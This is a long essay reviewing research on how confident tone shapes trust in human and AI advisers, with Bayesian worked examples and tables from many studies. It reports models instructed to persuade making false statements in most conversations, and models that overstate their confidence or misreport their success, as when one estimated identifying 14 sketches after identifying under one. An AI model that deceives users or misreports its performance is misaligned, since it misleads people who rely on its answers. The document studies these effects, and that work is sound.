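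The researchers had asked an AI tool to write inaccurate replies, and some were crude. One told a user with recurring heartburn to ignore it because heartburn is never dangerous, and only 11% believed it. More people, 36%, believed a reply that said a headache with disturbed vision was "probably just eye strain or dehydration". The errors that models make without being asked to are likely to be more like the headache reply. The researchers also judged the accuracy of the replies themselves, without asking a clinician.

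Some replies were meant to sound confident and others tentative, but participants rated them as sounding almost equally sure. Out of 7, accurate replies averaged 5.4 with confident wording and 5.3 with tentative wording. For inaccurate replies, the averages were 4.0 and 4.1, respectively. People seem to have rated the chatbot as sounding less sure when they doubted what it said, whatever its wording. Because the two wordings sounded so alike to participants, the study is a poor test of assertiveness.

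*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 participants, who thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. The assistant gave each of them false information in either a more or a less conversational style. Participants found the false claims more credible when the style was conversational, even the claim that ginger treats cancer better than chemotherapy. Some participants could click a button to check the answer, and those who did became more sceptical, though they may have been more doubtful to begin with.

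Unlike the HealthTap study, this experiment deliberately varied the style, so it is better evidence that style affects belief. But a conversational style is not the same as a fluent or assertive one. Every answer was also false, so the experiment cannot show whether a more conversational style would make true answers more credible by the same amount.

Readers sometimes reject a correct answer because it isn't what they wanted. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India who read chatbot consultations repeatedly took advice to rest as a failure to provide care. If the doctor prescribes nothing, one asked, "why would I take time from work and go to the doctor?" Someone who thinks this way may reject sound advice without believing it is false, and their low rating would look the same as a mistake about its accuracy.

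## The confidence heuristic among human advisers

The participant who trusted a chatbot's diagnosis because it "seemed pretty confident" was using what psychologists call the confidence heuristic, the rule of thumb that a more confident speaker knows more. People also apply it to witnesses, financial advisers and friends. The heuristic is often sensible, and we can work out when by using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

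### What a confident tone is worth

Suppose an adviser is right 60% of the time, and sounds confident in 80% of the cases where they are right and 30% of the cases where they are wrong. Out of 100 answers, 60 are right, and the adviser sounds confident about 48 of them. The other 40 are wrong, and the adviser sounds confident about 12 of those. A listener therefore hears 60 confident answers, of which 48 are right:

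P(right | confident) = (0.60 × 0.80) / (0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.30) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80

An answer from this adviser has a 60% chance of being right. That chance rises to 80% when the adviser sounds confident and falls to 30% when the adviser sounds hesitant, because only 12 of the 40 tentative answers are right. A listener who ignored the adviser's tone would lose useful information.

The value of a confident tone depends on how much more often the adviser uses it when right than when wrong. Here the ratio is 0.80 to 0.30, or about 2.7. If the adviser sounded confident about 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the ratio would be 1.5, and a confident answer would be right 69% of the time. If the adviser always sounded confident, the ratio would be 1, and the chance would stay at the 60% the listener already knew. A listener who had learned to trust the first adviser's tone and judged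 the always-confident adviser the same way would put the chance at 80%. The extra 20 points would be inflation in the strict sense, since the answers are no better.

How well people's confidence predicts their accuracy varies widely. Wixted and Wells (2017) concluded that, under proper testing conditions, an eyewitness's first identification of a suspect is surprisingly accurate if it is confident and prone to error if it is not. For advisers in general, *Trust is a two way street* describes the relation as weak to nonexistent. Using confidence to choose between two people's answers is riskier than using it to compare one person's answers, because one of the two may sound surer about everything.

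### Partners who want the same answer

Thomas and McFadyen proposed the heuristic in 1995 for two people who want the same outcome but know different amounts, such as friends choosing a restaurant when only one has heard reports of the food (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018, *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*). Each speaks as confidently as their knowledge warrants, and the less confident one gives way. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that such people reliably reach the best joint decision. The argument does not cover a used-car dealer, who may know more than the customer but wants something different.

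Pulford and colleagues tested the confidence heuristic on pairs of students. In the first experiment, both partners looked at the same photographs of nine suspects, and each had a computer-made likeness of the culprit. One partner's likeness strongly resembled one of the suspects, while the other's resembled none of them. They could talk for up to two minutes but could not see each other's likeness. Then each wrote down a choice. Each earned 40p if both chose the culprit, 20p if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they chose different people. In the other two experiments, the students had to say which of two geometric shapes was closer in size to a third.

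| Task | Students | Both chose as the better-informed partner's evidence suggested | Both chose something else | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 56 | 61% | 32% | 7% |
| Shapes | 82 | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Shapes, face to face or by instant message | 78 | 85% | 10% | 6% |

Students also reported more confidence in their choices when they had the better evidence, for example 84 out of 100 against 68 in the second experiment.

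The researchers varied the evidence and not the tone, so partners with better evidence might have prevailed through argument. In the first experiment, they could argue about facial details such as ears, hairstyles and earrings. Shapes left much less to discuss, and in the third experiment some conversations consisted of one student typing or saying a letter and the other agreeing. The better-informed partner still won more often with shapes than with faces, which suggests that signs of confidence explained much of this influence. One such sign was speed, as the student with better evidence suggested an answer first in 73% of trials in the third experiment. Students who more often suggested an answer first also got their way more often, even when their evidence was weak.

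Instant messaging worked as well as face-to-face conversation, so readers can evidently pick up confidence from short written messages.

However, students may have followed their partners without believing them, because the payments rewarded agreement. A student who doubted an insistent partner was still better off agreeing and earning at least 20p. There is some sign that students were also convinced. Those with weak evidence about the faces were 57% confident in their final choices, whereas people in a pilot study who judged the same poor likenesses alone were only about 37% confident. The gap is large, although the two groups were different people.

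### Two advisers with the same record

The heuristic is less helpful when someone has to choose between advisers who know the same amount. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students watch two fictional financial advisers estimate the chance that each of 24 stocks would rise. One adviser was moderate and reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the stated chances roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The other was overconfident. Both always predicted the same direction and were right about 18 of the stocks, but the overconfident adviser's estimates were 15 points more extreme, such as 80% when the moderate adviser said 65%.

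Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* reports that two thirds of the students chose the overconfident adviser when asked which one they would rather hire. Confidence also made this adviser seem more knowledgeable to the students. In the third experiment, it led them to think that this adviser had been right more often, which means that they misremembered or misjudged a record they had just seen. Both beliefs were related to their preferences.

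Price and Stone suggested that students may instead have preferred the extreme adviser because those forecasts gave a clearer answer. The extreme forecast was also closer to the actual outcome for 18 of the 24 stocks, because it went further in the right direction, while it was further off for the other six. A student who compared the advisers stock by stock could therefore judge the extreme adviser more accurate without using a confidence heuristic.

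### Why sellers sound surer than they are

If buyers prefer confident advisers, advisers have a reason to sound confident. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) had people try to sell their advice. In one experiment the advisers competed for customers, and in another each adviser was paired with a customer. Advisers overstated their certainty in both experiments, which helped them sell, and they overstated it more when they had rivals. In a third study, competition had this effect even when some advisers were better than others.

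Two accounts from 2009 describe an experiment by Moore that is probably an early version of this work. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs over eight rounds. Before each guess, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Ariely (2009) explains in *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise* that buyers could see how each adviser had spread their percentages, but not which weights the percentages referred to. One adviser might have put 70% on one ten-pound range and 15% on each range next to it, while another put 100% on one range. Buyers tended to choose advisers like the second, and over the rounds the advice became more precise but not more accurate.

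Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, which reproduces a *New Scientist* report, notes that the advice stopped growing more precise when buyers had only one adviser and just decided whether to buy. It also notes that buyers in later rounds tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their attraction to confidence outweighed this.

Competition encourages advisers to exaggerate their confidence. If four equally skilled advisers all honestly say they are 70% sure, each has about a quarter of the customers. An adviser who says 80% instead takes customers from the other three, with no immediate penalty because customers cannot yet tell who is right. The others have to follow or lose business. When all four say 100%, each is back to a quarter of the customers, but the customers have lost a cue that used to help them. No adviser can return to honest figures alone without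 losing sales. An adviser with no rivals gains less from exaggerating because customers have no surer-sounding adviser to turn to.

In *Leadership & overconfidence*, Moore and Bazerman (2023) call a similar process among politicians a confidence "arms race". Politicians can win votes by showing more confidence than their rivals, but voters choose well only if that confidence reflects competence.

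Buyers' preference for confident advisers could also do damage without deliberate exaggeration, because some people sincerely overrate their own accuracy and will be chosen more often than their skill warrants. Radzevick and Moore's advisers were overconfident even without competitors, which fits a general human tendency to give estimates that are too precise. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is…*, attribute part of advisers' overconfidence to this tendency, but note research suggesting that advisers also knowingly overstate their confidence. Van Zant's *Strategically overconfident (to a fault)* (2021), part of that research, points to self-promotion as a motive. Better training in judging one's own accuracy would help sincere advisers but would not change what the others gain by exaggerating.

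### When listeners find out

The calibration hypothesis holds that overconfidence backfires once listeners can compare an adviser's confidence with the facts. It comes from experiments on testimony, beginning with *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007). People read about two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. According to The Psychologist, they found the unconfident one more credible after learning that both had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day.

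MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) concluded from two further experiments that people presume a speaker is well calibrated until they get evidence about the speaker's calibration. On this view, the confidence heuristic is a starting assumption that people drop when the evidence contradicts it.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. Suppose a listener knows that an adviser is right 60% of the time, but not which of two kinds of speaker the adviser is. One kind, from the first example, sounds confident about 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The other is a bluffer who always sounds confident. If the listener thinks the two are equally likely, a confident answer has a 67.5% chance of being right. Bluffers make confident errors more often, so after one such error the chance that the adviser is a bluffer rises from 50% to 77%, and the next confident answer has only a 63% chance of being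 right. If the adviser had hedged the wrong answer, the listener would know they were not a bluffer, and their next confident answer would have an 80% chance of being right. In practice, any error would also make the listener doubt the adviser's skill, so even a hedged error would reduce the listener's trust somewhat.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested the hypothesis with real incentives. They asked 184 people to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Participants divided 100% among fourteen ten-pound ranges, then received advice such as "65% confident" in one range, and could revise their estimates. The researchers told them that their adviser had seen a full-length picture, but the advisers were fictional. Confident advisers claimed 95% certainty on average and tentative ones 30%. Accurate advisers named the right range for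 the first five photographs, while inaccurate ones missed it by two to four ranges each time. Participants learned the true weight after each photograph.

On a five-point scale, participants rated the credibility of accurate advisers at 4.00 when the advisers were confident and 3.67 when they were tentative. Among inaccurate advisers, they rated the confident ones lower (2.23) than the tentative ones (2.84). Participants moved 84% of the way towards the advice of accurate advisers and 54% of the way towards that of inaccurate ones, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference to how far they moved.

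In the second study, 377 participants judged five photographs. Some got free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, some got none, and some could get it by giving up one lottery ticket per photograph.

| Feedback | Credibility of confident and tentative advisers | How far participants moved towards confident and tentative advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 3.40 and 3.62 | 72% and 63% |
| None | 3.54 and 3.20 | 93% and 60% |
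| One ticket | No significant difference | 77% and 54% |

Neither difference in the first row is significant, but free feedback again hurt advisers who were confident and wrong (2.39, against 2.98 for the tentative ones). Without feedback, confident advisers were more credible and much more influential, whether or not they were right. When feedback cost a ticket, they were still more influential.

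Participants who got no feedback may have had good reason to follow confident advisers. If they took the figures at face value, an adviser who is 95% sure deserves more weight than one who is 30% sure, although 30% on one range out of fourteen is still about four times what a guess would achieve. These participants rated confident advisers only 3.54 for credibility, yet moved 93% of the way to their answers. When participants could see that a confident adviser was accurate, they rated that adviser 4.41 but moved no further. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have underestimated how much participants relied on confident advisers whose record they did not know.

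Confidence can also keep an adviser's errors from being discovered. Only 44% of participants who could buy feedback ever did. That may have been sensible, since a check cost one ticket and a photograph could earn them at most two. But the price was the same for everyone, and participants with a confident adviser bought feedback 0.63 times on average, compared with 1.58 times for those with a tentative one. They checked least when an error would have been most informative, because a 30-pound miss counts more against an adviser who claims to be 95% sure than against one who claims to be 30% sure and so expects to miss most of the time.

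Even free feedback has to be clear to turn people against an overconfident adviser. Price and Stone's students received feedback, but most still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the students apparently had no money at stake and that the 15-point exaggeration may have been too small to notice. A rough calculation supports the second reason. Over 24 stocks, an adviser who is right 75% of the time in the long run will typically score about 9 points above or below that by luck, so even a student who kept careful records could not be sure the exaggeration was real. The advisers in the weight study claimed 95% confidence and were wrong every time, which was much easier to notice.

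How an adviser expresses confidence matters too. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) compared verbal with nonverbal expressions. Nathan Meikle said in Mendoza College of Business' *Research* (2018) that candidates who showed excessive confidence nonverbally remained the most trusted choice even after people learned that it was excessive. This is probably because people can find a bold statement to be false, whereas posture and manner contain no definite claim to check.

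### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) showed that advisers need not hide all uncertainty, even if people trust confident advisers more. Its 11 studies, with 4,806 participants, separated advisers who seem unsure from advice that describes an uncertain event. An unsure adviser might say "I am not sure" before predicting that the Chicago Cubs will win a baseball game. A confident adviser might say that the Cubs will win, give them a 57% chance, call them the more likely winners, or predict that two basketball teams will score between 197 and 217 points.

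Participants rated confident advisers more favourably than those who said they were not sure. They did not mark advisers down for giving probabilities or ranges, and when choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to choose the one who gave uncertain advice. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) reports one exception, which was that participants disliked it when confident-seeming advisers added "probably".

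Later studies by Gaertig and Simmons tested whether people are more likely to follow advice that includes an interval. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants made forecasts, mostly of sports results, and then saw the best guess of a statistical model or, in two studies, a human adviser. Some also saw an interval, for example that two football teams had a 75% chance of scoring between 30 and 60 points in total, with 45 as the best guess. In most studies, participants then chose whether to stake their bonus on their own forecast or the advice. In all but one study, those who saw an interval were more inclined to follow the advice, though the difference was not always significant. An interval may help because people whose own guess falls outside it can see that they are probably wrong. If so, the extra trust is justified, because the interval adds information.

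These results fit the Bayesian account. An adviser who says "I am not sure" reveals that someone else may know more. An adviser who gives a team a 57% chance of winning is describing the uncertainty of the game itself, and even the best-informed adviser could not honestly say much more than that. Someone who says flatly that the Cubs will win claims knowledge that nobody has. *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) reports a similar contrast between certainty that speakers claim for themselves and certainty that they attribute to the facts.

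The distinction between giving a probability and admitting uncertainty is harder to apply to settled facts. Water has a definite boiling point on the summit of Everest, so an adviser who says there is a 57% chance that it is 85 °C is admitting ignorance, much like one who says "I'm not certain." The hedges that weakened an AI's influence in the experiment by Wu's group were of this kind. Gaertig and Simmons also gave participants only good advice in their 2018 studies, so those studies cannot show whether a probability or a range makes bad advice more persuasive too.

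Some listeners distrust high confidence even without feedback. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, but high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and judged moderately confident forecasters more expert, unless the situation suggested that the outcome was close to certain. The pattern held for single forecasters and for choices between them, with evidence from financial advice, product performance and sport.

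This seems to conflict with Price and Stone's third experiment, which suggested that students with a greater need for cognition (enjoyment of thinking) were more drawn to the extreme adviser. But enjoying thinking is different from resisting a tempting wrong answer, and only the second clearly helps against a confident manner.

Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied between predictions, even if their average confidence was lower. This is a reasonable cue for someone who cannot check any of the answers, because an adviser who sometimes hedges may be hedging on the weaker answers, while constant confidence gives a listener no way to tell good answers from bad. But confidence can vary without tracking accuracy. If an adviser who was right 60% of the time sounded confident about every second answer, regardless of what they knew, they would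 be right 60% of the time whether or not they sounded confident, and would probably still seem more expert than an adviser who always sounded sure.

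## Whether users learn to discount a confident AI adviser

People trust a confident human adviser less once they see that the advice was wrong, as Sah and colleagues found in a study where participants guessed strangers' weights. AI users could learn the same lesson, but an assistant's tone would have to vary with what it knows, and users would have to find out when its advice was wrong and remember this when they ask the next question. If the tone does not vary, users who discover errors can only trust all of the assistant's answers less, including the good ones.

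### How well stated confidence follows correctness

A user can ask an assistant how sure it is. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested how informative the reply is. Four models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 4, answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Later, each model saw its answer again and either let it go to an imaginary user or replaced it with "I don't know".

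The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUC between 0.51 and 0.68. It was better at predicting whether a model would stand by its answer. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to the options were a better guide to correctness (0.62 to 0.80), but users of a chat program do not see them. In a further test, with four models that reasoned step by step before answering, stated confidence again predicted whether the models would stand by their answers better than it predicted whether those answers were correct.

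A rough calculation shows how much users could learn from such a weak signal. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and sounds confident about the half of its answers that it rates most likely to be correct. If the ratings follow the bell curves of signal detection theory and have an AUC of 0.60, its confident answers will be right about 67% of the time and its hesitant ones about 53%. With an AUC of 0.75, these figures would be 78% and 42%. The human adviser in the Bayesian example was right 80% of the time when confident and 30% when hesitant.

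Stated confidence may also be least reliable on hard questions. ActuIA's *GPT more confident on difficult tasks where it makes the most mistakes* describes a preregistered study of GPT-4o, ChatGPT and o3. The models were overconfident overall, most of all on difficult tasks, but underconfident on easy ones. Failure does not always lower a model's confidence, either. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an experiment in which a Gemini model predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified about 14.

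Researchers asked for these ratings, and ordinary prose may carry more or less information. The best evidence on prose is the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, whose participants reached an AUC of about 0.6 after reading models' default explanations. An assistant's tone is therefore a weak cue to accuracy, and users can learn little from it even with perfect feedback.

### The confidence people expect of a machine

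An AI assistant may seem confident even before it writes anything assertive. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven preregistered experiments with a total of 506 participants. In the first, participants watched an agent choose which of two patches of visual noise hid a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the agent had seemed, from 0 to 100. They believed they were watching another person in some rounds and a robot in others. The researchers generated both agents' choices and response times by the same rules.

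Participants gave the robot an average of 54 and the person 46. The gap remained when both agents responded with machine-like speed (64 against 52) and when the only difference was the label "computer algorithm" (57 against 48). It shrank to four points when the agents compared the populations of countries, and disappeared overall when they named the emotion on a face. In another experiment, participants made their own choice, saw an adviser's, and could then switch. Their odds of switching were about four times as high when they thought the adviser was an algorithm.

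The last experiment tested whether beliefs about ability cause the effect. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. In a second round both were right 65% of the time, but participants still rated the previously better one as more confident (58.9 against 55.1). So believing that an agent is capable makes it seem more confident. This may not explain the whole gap between machines and people, because the effect was less than half as large as in the first experiment, and the experiment didn't vary what participants believed about machines compared with people.

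The agents in these experiments used no words, so the results concern expectations, not writing style. In the first experiment, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed as participants watched more choices. Watching the agents perform seems to partly correct people's expectations, at least when people can see the task for themselves.

### Learning from an adviser's mistakes

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether people learn to discount an unreliable adviser in the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions in a chat with an adviser that argued for one of the options, and answered again. On the first four questions the adviser was always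 right, right half the time or never right. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many participants adopted its answer.

Participants saw the correct answer after each chat in some experiments but not in others. The table shows the share who adopted the adviser's answer to the last question.

| Experiment | Always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
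|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: AI, feedback | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human adviser, feedback | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The percentages are lower in the third experiment because participants were harder to persuade on the last question. In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant was unsure of. In the third, it was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser's answer was always wrong.

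Participants who got no feedback did not learn to discount the bad adviser. In the second experiment, it persuaded as many of them as the good adviser did, even after four wrong answers in a row. In the third, it persuaded 48% of them and the good adviser persuaded 38%, but the gap was not statistically significant, so it does not show that people preferred the worse adviser. The third experiment randomly assigned its 420 participants to feedback or no feedback, so it is the strongest evidence that feedback produced the difference between the two groups.

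Feedback cut the bad adviser's success rate from 48% to 21% and raised the good adviser's from 38% to 67%. The study was designed so that everyone in that 67% gave up a correct answer, but trusting the adviser was still sensible. It had a perfect record, while participants' own certainty was a poor guide, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. In their fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it on the first question, which left little room for a good record to increase trust. Their third experiment suggests that people can also gain trust, at least when the adviser contradicts something they feel sure of.

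Learning was also incomplete. With two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, since the user can pick the other option. Yet 61% of the participants in the first experiment still adopted its answer after seeing it fail four times. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so their ratings suggested more learning than their choices did.

Participants without feedback noticed some errors as they happened. On the first four questions of the third experiment, an AI that disagreed with them changed their minds 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But resisting the bad adviser on those questions did not make them more resistant on the last one. They seem to have doubted particular answers without concluding that the adviser was unreliable.

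Some participants in the third experiment got no conversation, only a message that flatly stated which answer was correct and gave no reasons. This assertive claim alone changed 17% of participants' answers to the last question, compared with 42% for a conversation. The researchers did not vary the style of the conversations, so the results don't show how much the models' fluency or tone contributed to persuasion.

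### Human advisers in the same role

Across all questions in the fourth experiment, participants' final answers matched the AI adviser's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures include questions on which the participant and adviser agreed from the start. The human advisers were other participants, and the researchers told them which answer to defend, whether or not they believed it. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. When defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. For example, one claimed that helium makes a balloon defy gravity.

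The comparison is therefore between a well-informed AI and lay people who may know nothing about the subject. A physics teacher might well have matched the AI. This gap in knowledge may also explain why a perfect record helped the AI but barely helped the human advisers, since a bad explanation can undermine a right answer.

### Models that argue on instruction

The researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to give false information. When the models defended a wrong answer, they made false statements in 94% of conversations. An ordinary assistant has no instruction to win an argument and normally gives the answer it rates as most likely. This difference affects how the percentages apply to ordinary assistants, though not all in the same direction.

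Models instructed to argue a position probably hold out longer than ordinary assistants when a user objects. They still gave up their assigned position in 4% of conversations, and when they did, their success rate with participants who had disagreed fell from 71% to 8%. An assistant that backs down more readily would persuade fewer people to accept its mistakes.

On the other hand, an error that a model makes on its own may be harder to notice than one that researchers impose, because the model is less likely to contradict itself when arguing for it. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. Models that had to argue for day 5 gave up 54% of the time, because the claim is hard to defend.

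An adviser that is never right is also the easiest to catch. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, a user who checks five answers has a 59% chance of finding all five correct. That user would learn from feedback much more slowly than the participants in the experiment did. The 48% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ordinary assistants mislead people. The finding that people do not learn without feedback depends less on the instruction to argue, because it also held for the bare messages, which changed 19% of answers when the AI had been right and 16% when it had been wrong.

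### Confidence without feedback

People who get no feedback can even grow more confident after bad advice. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. In their second study, they randomly assigned some of the 300 participants to receive a GPT-4 plan from which the researchers had deleted a key step. Those who saw the advice became more confident in the AI and in themselves. Participants who used it wrote more detailed plans but failed to check the advice thoroughly and missed important information. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, reports a similar pattern on logic tests. People who used AI scored higher than those who worked alone but overestimated how well they had done.

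Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 participants faced six questions about films, such as what vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. Participants could leave any question unanswered. In one experiment, the share of "I don't know" responses was 44% among people without AI and 3% among people who could ask for its advice.

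Among participants with no money at stake, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% in the three later experiments. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presents these figures and the 44% and 3% as if they came from the same people. Average confidence among participants with no money at stake rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

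The researchers chose the questions so that the AI would fail. They asked about small visual details, which few texts describe, and used Step 3.5 Flash, a model that almost always got them wrong. In the experiments after the first, they showed participants pre-saved wrong answers. Three stronger models they tried, including GPT-5.5, got most of the questions right. The fall in accuracy therefore shows the harm from following bad advice, not the effect of using a typical assistant.

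The scoring also favoured people without AI. "A car" counted as correct for the question about the vehicle, so a vague guess could score while the AI's more specific answer, "Fiat 500", was wrong. Some of the answers that AI users would have got right without AI would probably have been lucky guesses.

In half of the conditions in the last three experiments, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for not answering. The table shows the results of an experiment that reminded participants of this rule at every question. Wrong answers make up the remainder after the other two columns.

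| Condition | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

At these rates, a participant with money at stake would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. The base payment was only 30 pence. Participants with money at stake asked the AI less often than those without (4.5 times out of six, against 5.3), but still relied on it far too much.

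Participants in the study by Marcoccia and colleagues were never told how they were doing, so they did not know that the assistant's advice was usually wrong. Someone whose assistant is usually right has a good reason to answer when it offers an answer, so participants may have been delegating sensibly when they said "I don't know" less often, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the wrong advice rules this out. The study shows that, without feedback, even people who stood to lose money mostly failed to notice when they should not trust the assistant. It does not show that the AI's fluency caused the drop in "I don't know" answers, because no group got wrong advice from a person or a printed sheet.

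### Carrying the lesson to other tasks

Users who learn from feedback still have to apply what they learn. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant on ten grammar questions, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures, in varying order. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants saw the correct answer after every question and then estimated how likely the assistant was to get the next one right.

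Participants' estimates of the assistant's accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. For every 10 points that participants added to their estimate by the end of one task, they also began the next kind of task with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who finished the grammar questions thinking the assistant was right 40% of the time, rather than 80%, would begin the trip-planning task with an estimate 12 to 16 points lower.

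Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh on each task as the rational choice. It was rational in their experiment because the researchers had set the AI's accuracy on each task separately. Outside the laboratory, one model handles all the tasks, and poor performance on one may well be evidence about its performance on the others. Some carry-over is then reasonable, but the right amount depends on how closely the model's abilities are correlated, which few users can know.

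### Where users find out quickly

Feedback in these experiments was immediate, accurate and complete. Participants even learned whether answers they had chosen not to use were correct, whereas a user who rejects an assistant's advice may never learn that it was right. Jones and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, feedback on financial, dietary and career advice comes late, and many historical, political and personal questions never get a definite answer. The table gives everyday examples.

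| Question put to the assistant | What would reveal an error | When |
|---|---|---|
| Code for a small program | The program crashes or gives the wrong result | Seconds, for errors that show |
| How to change a phone setting | The menu is not where the assistant said | A minute |
| What an article says | The article itself | Minutes, if the user opens it |
| How to cook a dish | The taste | An hour or so |
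| Whether a rash needs a doctor | The rash gets worse, though it may also clear up despite bad advice | Days or weeks |
| Which job to take or fund to buy | The outcome, which also depends on luck | Years |
| Why a war began, or what a friend meant | Nothing decisive | Perhaps never |

Whether a user can catch an error depends as much on the user as on the subject. Biswas and colleagues count grammar among the things that users can check, but this is not true of someone writing in a language they are still learning. Someone at home who reads that water boils at 85 °C on the summit of Everest will probably never find out that this is wrong, while a climber there with a thermometer could find out in minutes. People usually ask an assistant about things they do not know, so they are often in the position of the reader at home.

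Fast feedback in one field can also raise trust in another field where users get no feedback. A programmer who sees the assistant's code run correctly for a month may have good reason to trust its programming 20 points more. If the pattern Biswas and colleagues found holds outside the laboratory, the same programmer would start out with 6 to 8 points more trust in its answer about a rash, although running the code did not test its medical knowledge.

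## Whether equal fluency makes assistants compete on accuracy

Competition might protect users who get no feedback on the answers they receive. If the assistants that answer correctly attracted more users, developers would have a reason to improve accuracy, and even people who never check anything would benefit. An optimist could argue that this has to happen now that all the assistants write well:

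1. All leading assistants write fluently.
2. A feature that every assistant shares cannot decide which one a user picks.
3. Users want correct answers.
4. Therefore users will pick assistants by their accuracy.

The first two steps are sound if fluency means only grammar, organisation and clear phrasing. But the conclusion does not follow from them. Users may choose by another surface feature that still varies, such as length, and people who want correct answers may not recognise them.

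Differences in basic writing quality between assistants are small. Hosking's group found almost no grammar or spelling errors in model outputs as early as 2023. Language models also make people's writing more alike. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had three models polish 2,000 Reddit stories and research abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT's release. The polished texts kept nearly the same meaning, but their complexity varied 21% to 50% less. Assistants that all write clearly can still differ in how much they write and how sure they sound.

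### When polished writing took effort

Good writing used to help readers judge a writer because it was hard to produce. Economists call such a feature a costly signal, and Michael Spence's 1973 theory explains why the cost matters. For example, if a letter tailored to a $200 job raises a freelance programmer's chance of winning it by five percentage points, the letter is worth $10 on average. A capable programmer, who quickly sees what the job involves, might write it in $4 worth of time, while a weak one might need $15 worth. Only the capable programmer gains by writing it, so an employer who receives a letter can infer that its writer is probably capable. If an AI tool cuts the cost to ten cents for both, both will send one, and the employer can no longer tell them apart by their letters.

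Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured a change of this kind on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it responded to the particular job. The table compares proposals from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with those from late March 2024 onwards.

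| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Spread of scores (standard deviation) | 2.96 | 4.63 |
| Price cut that helps an applicant as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
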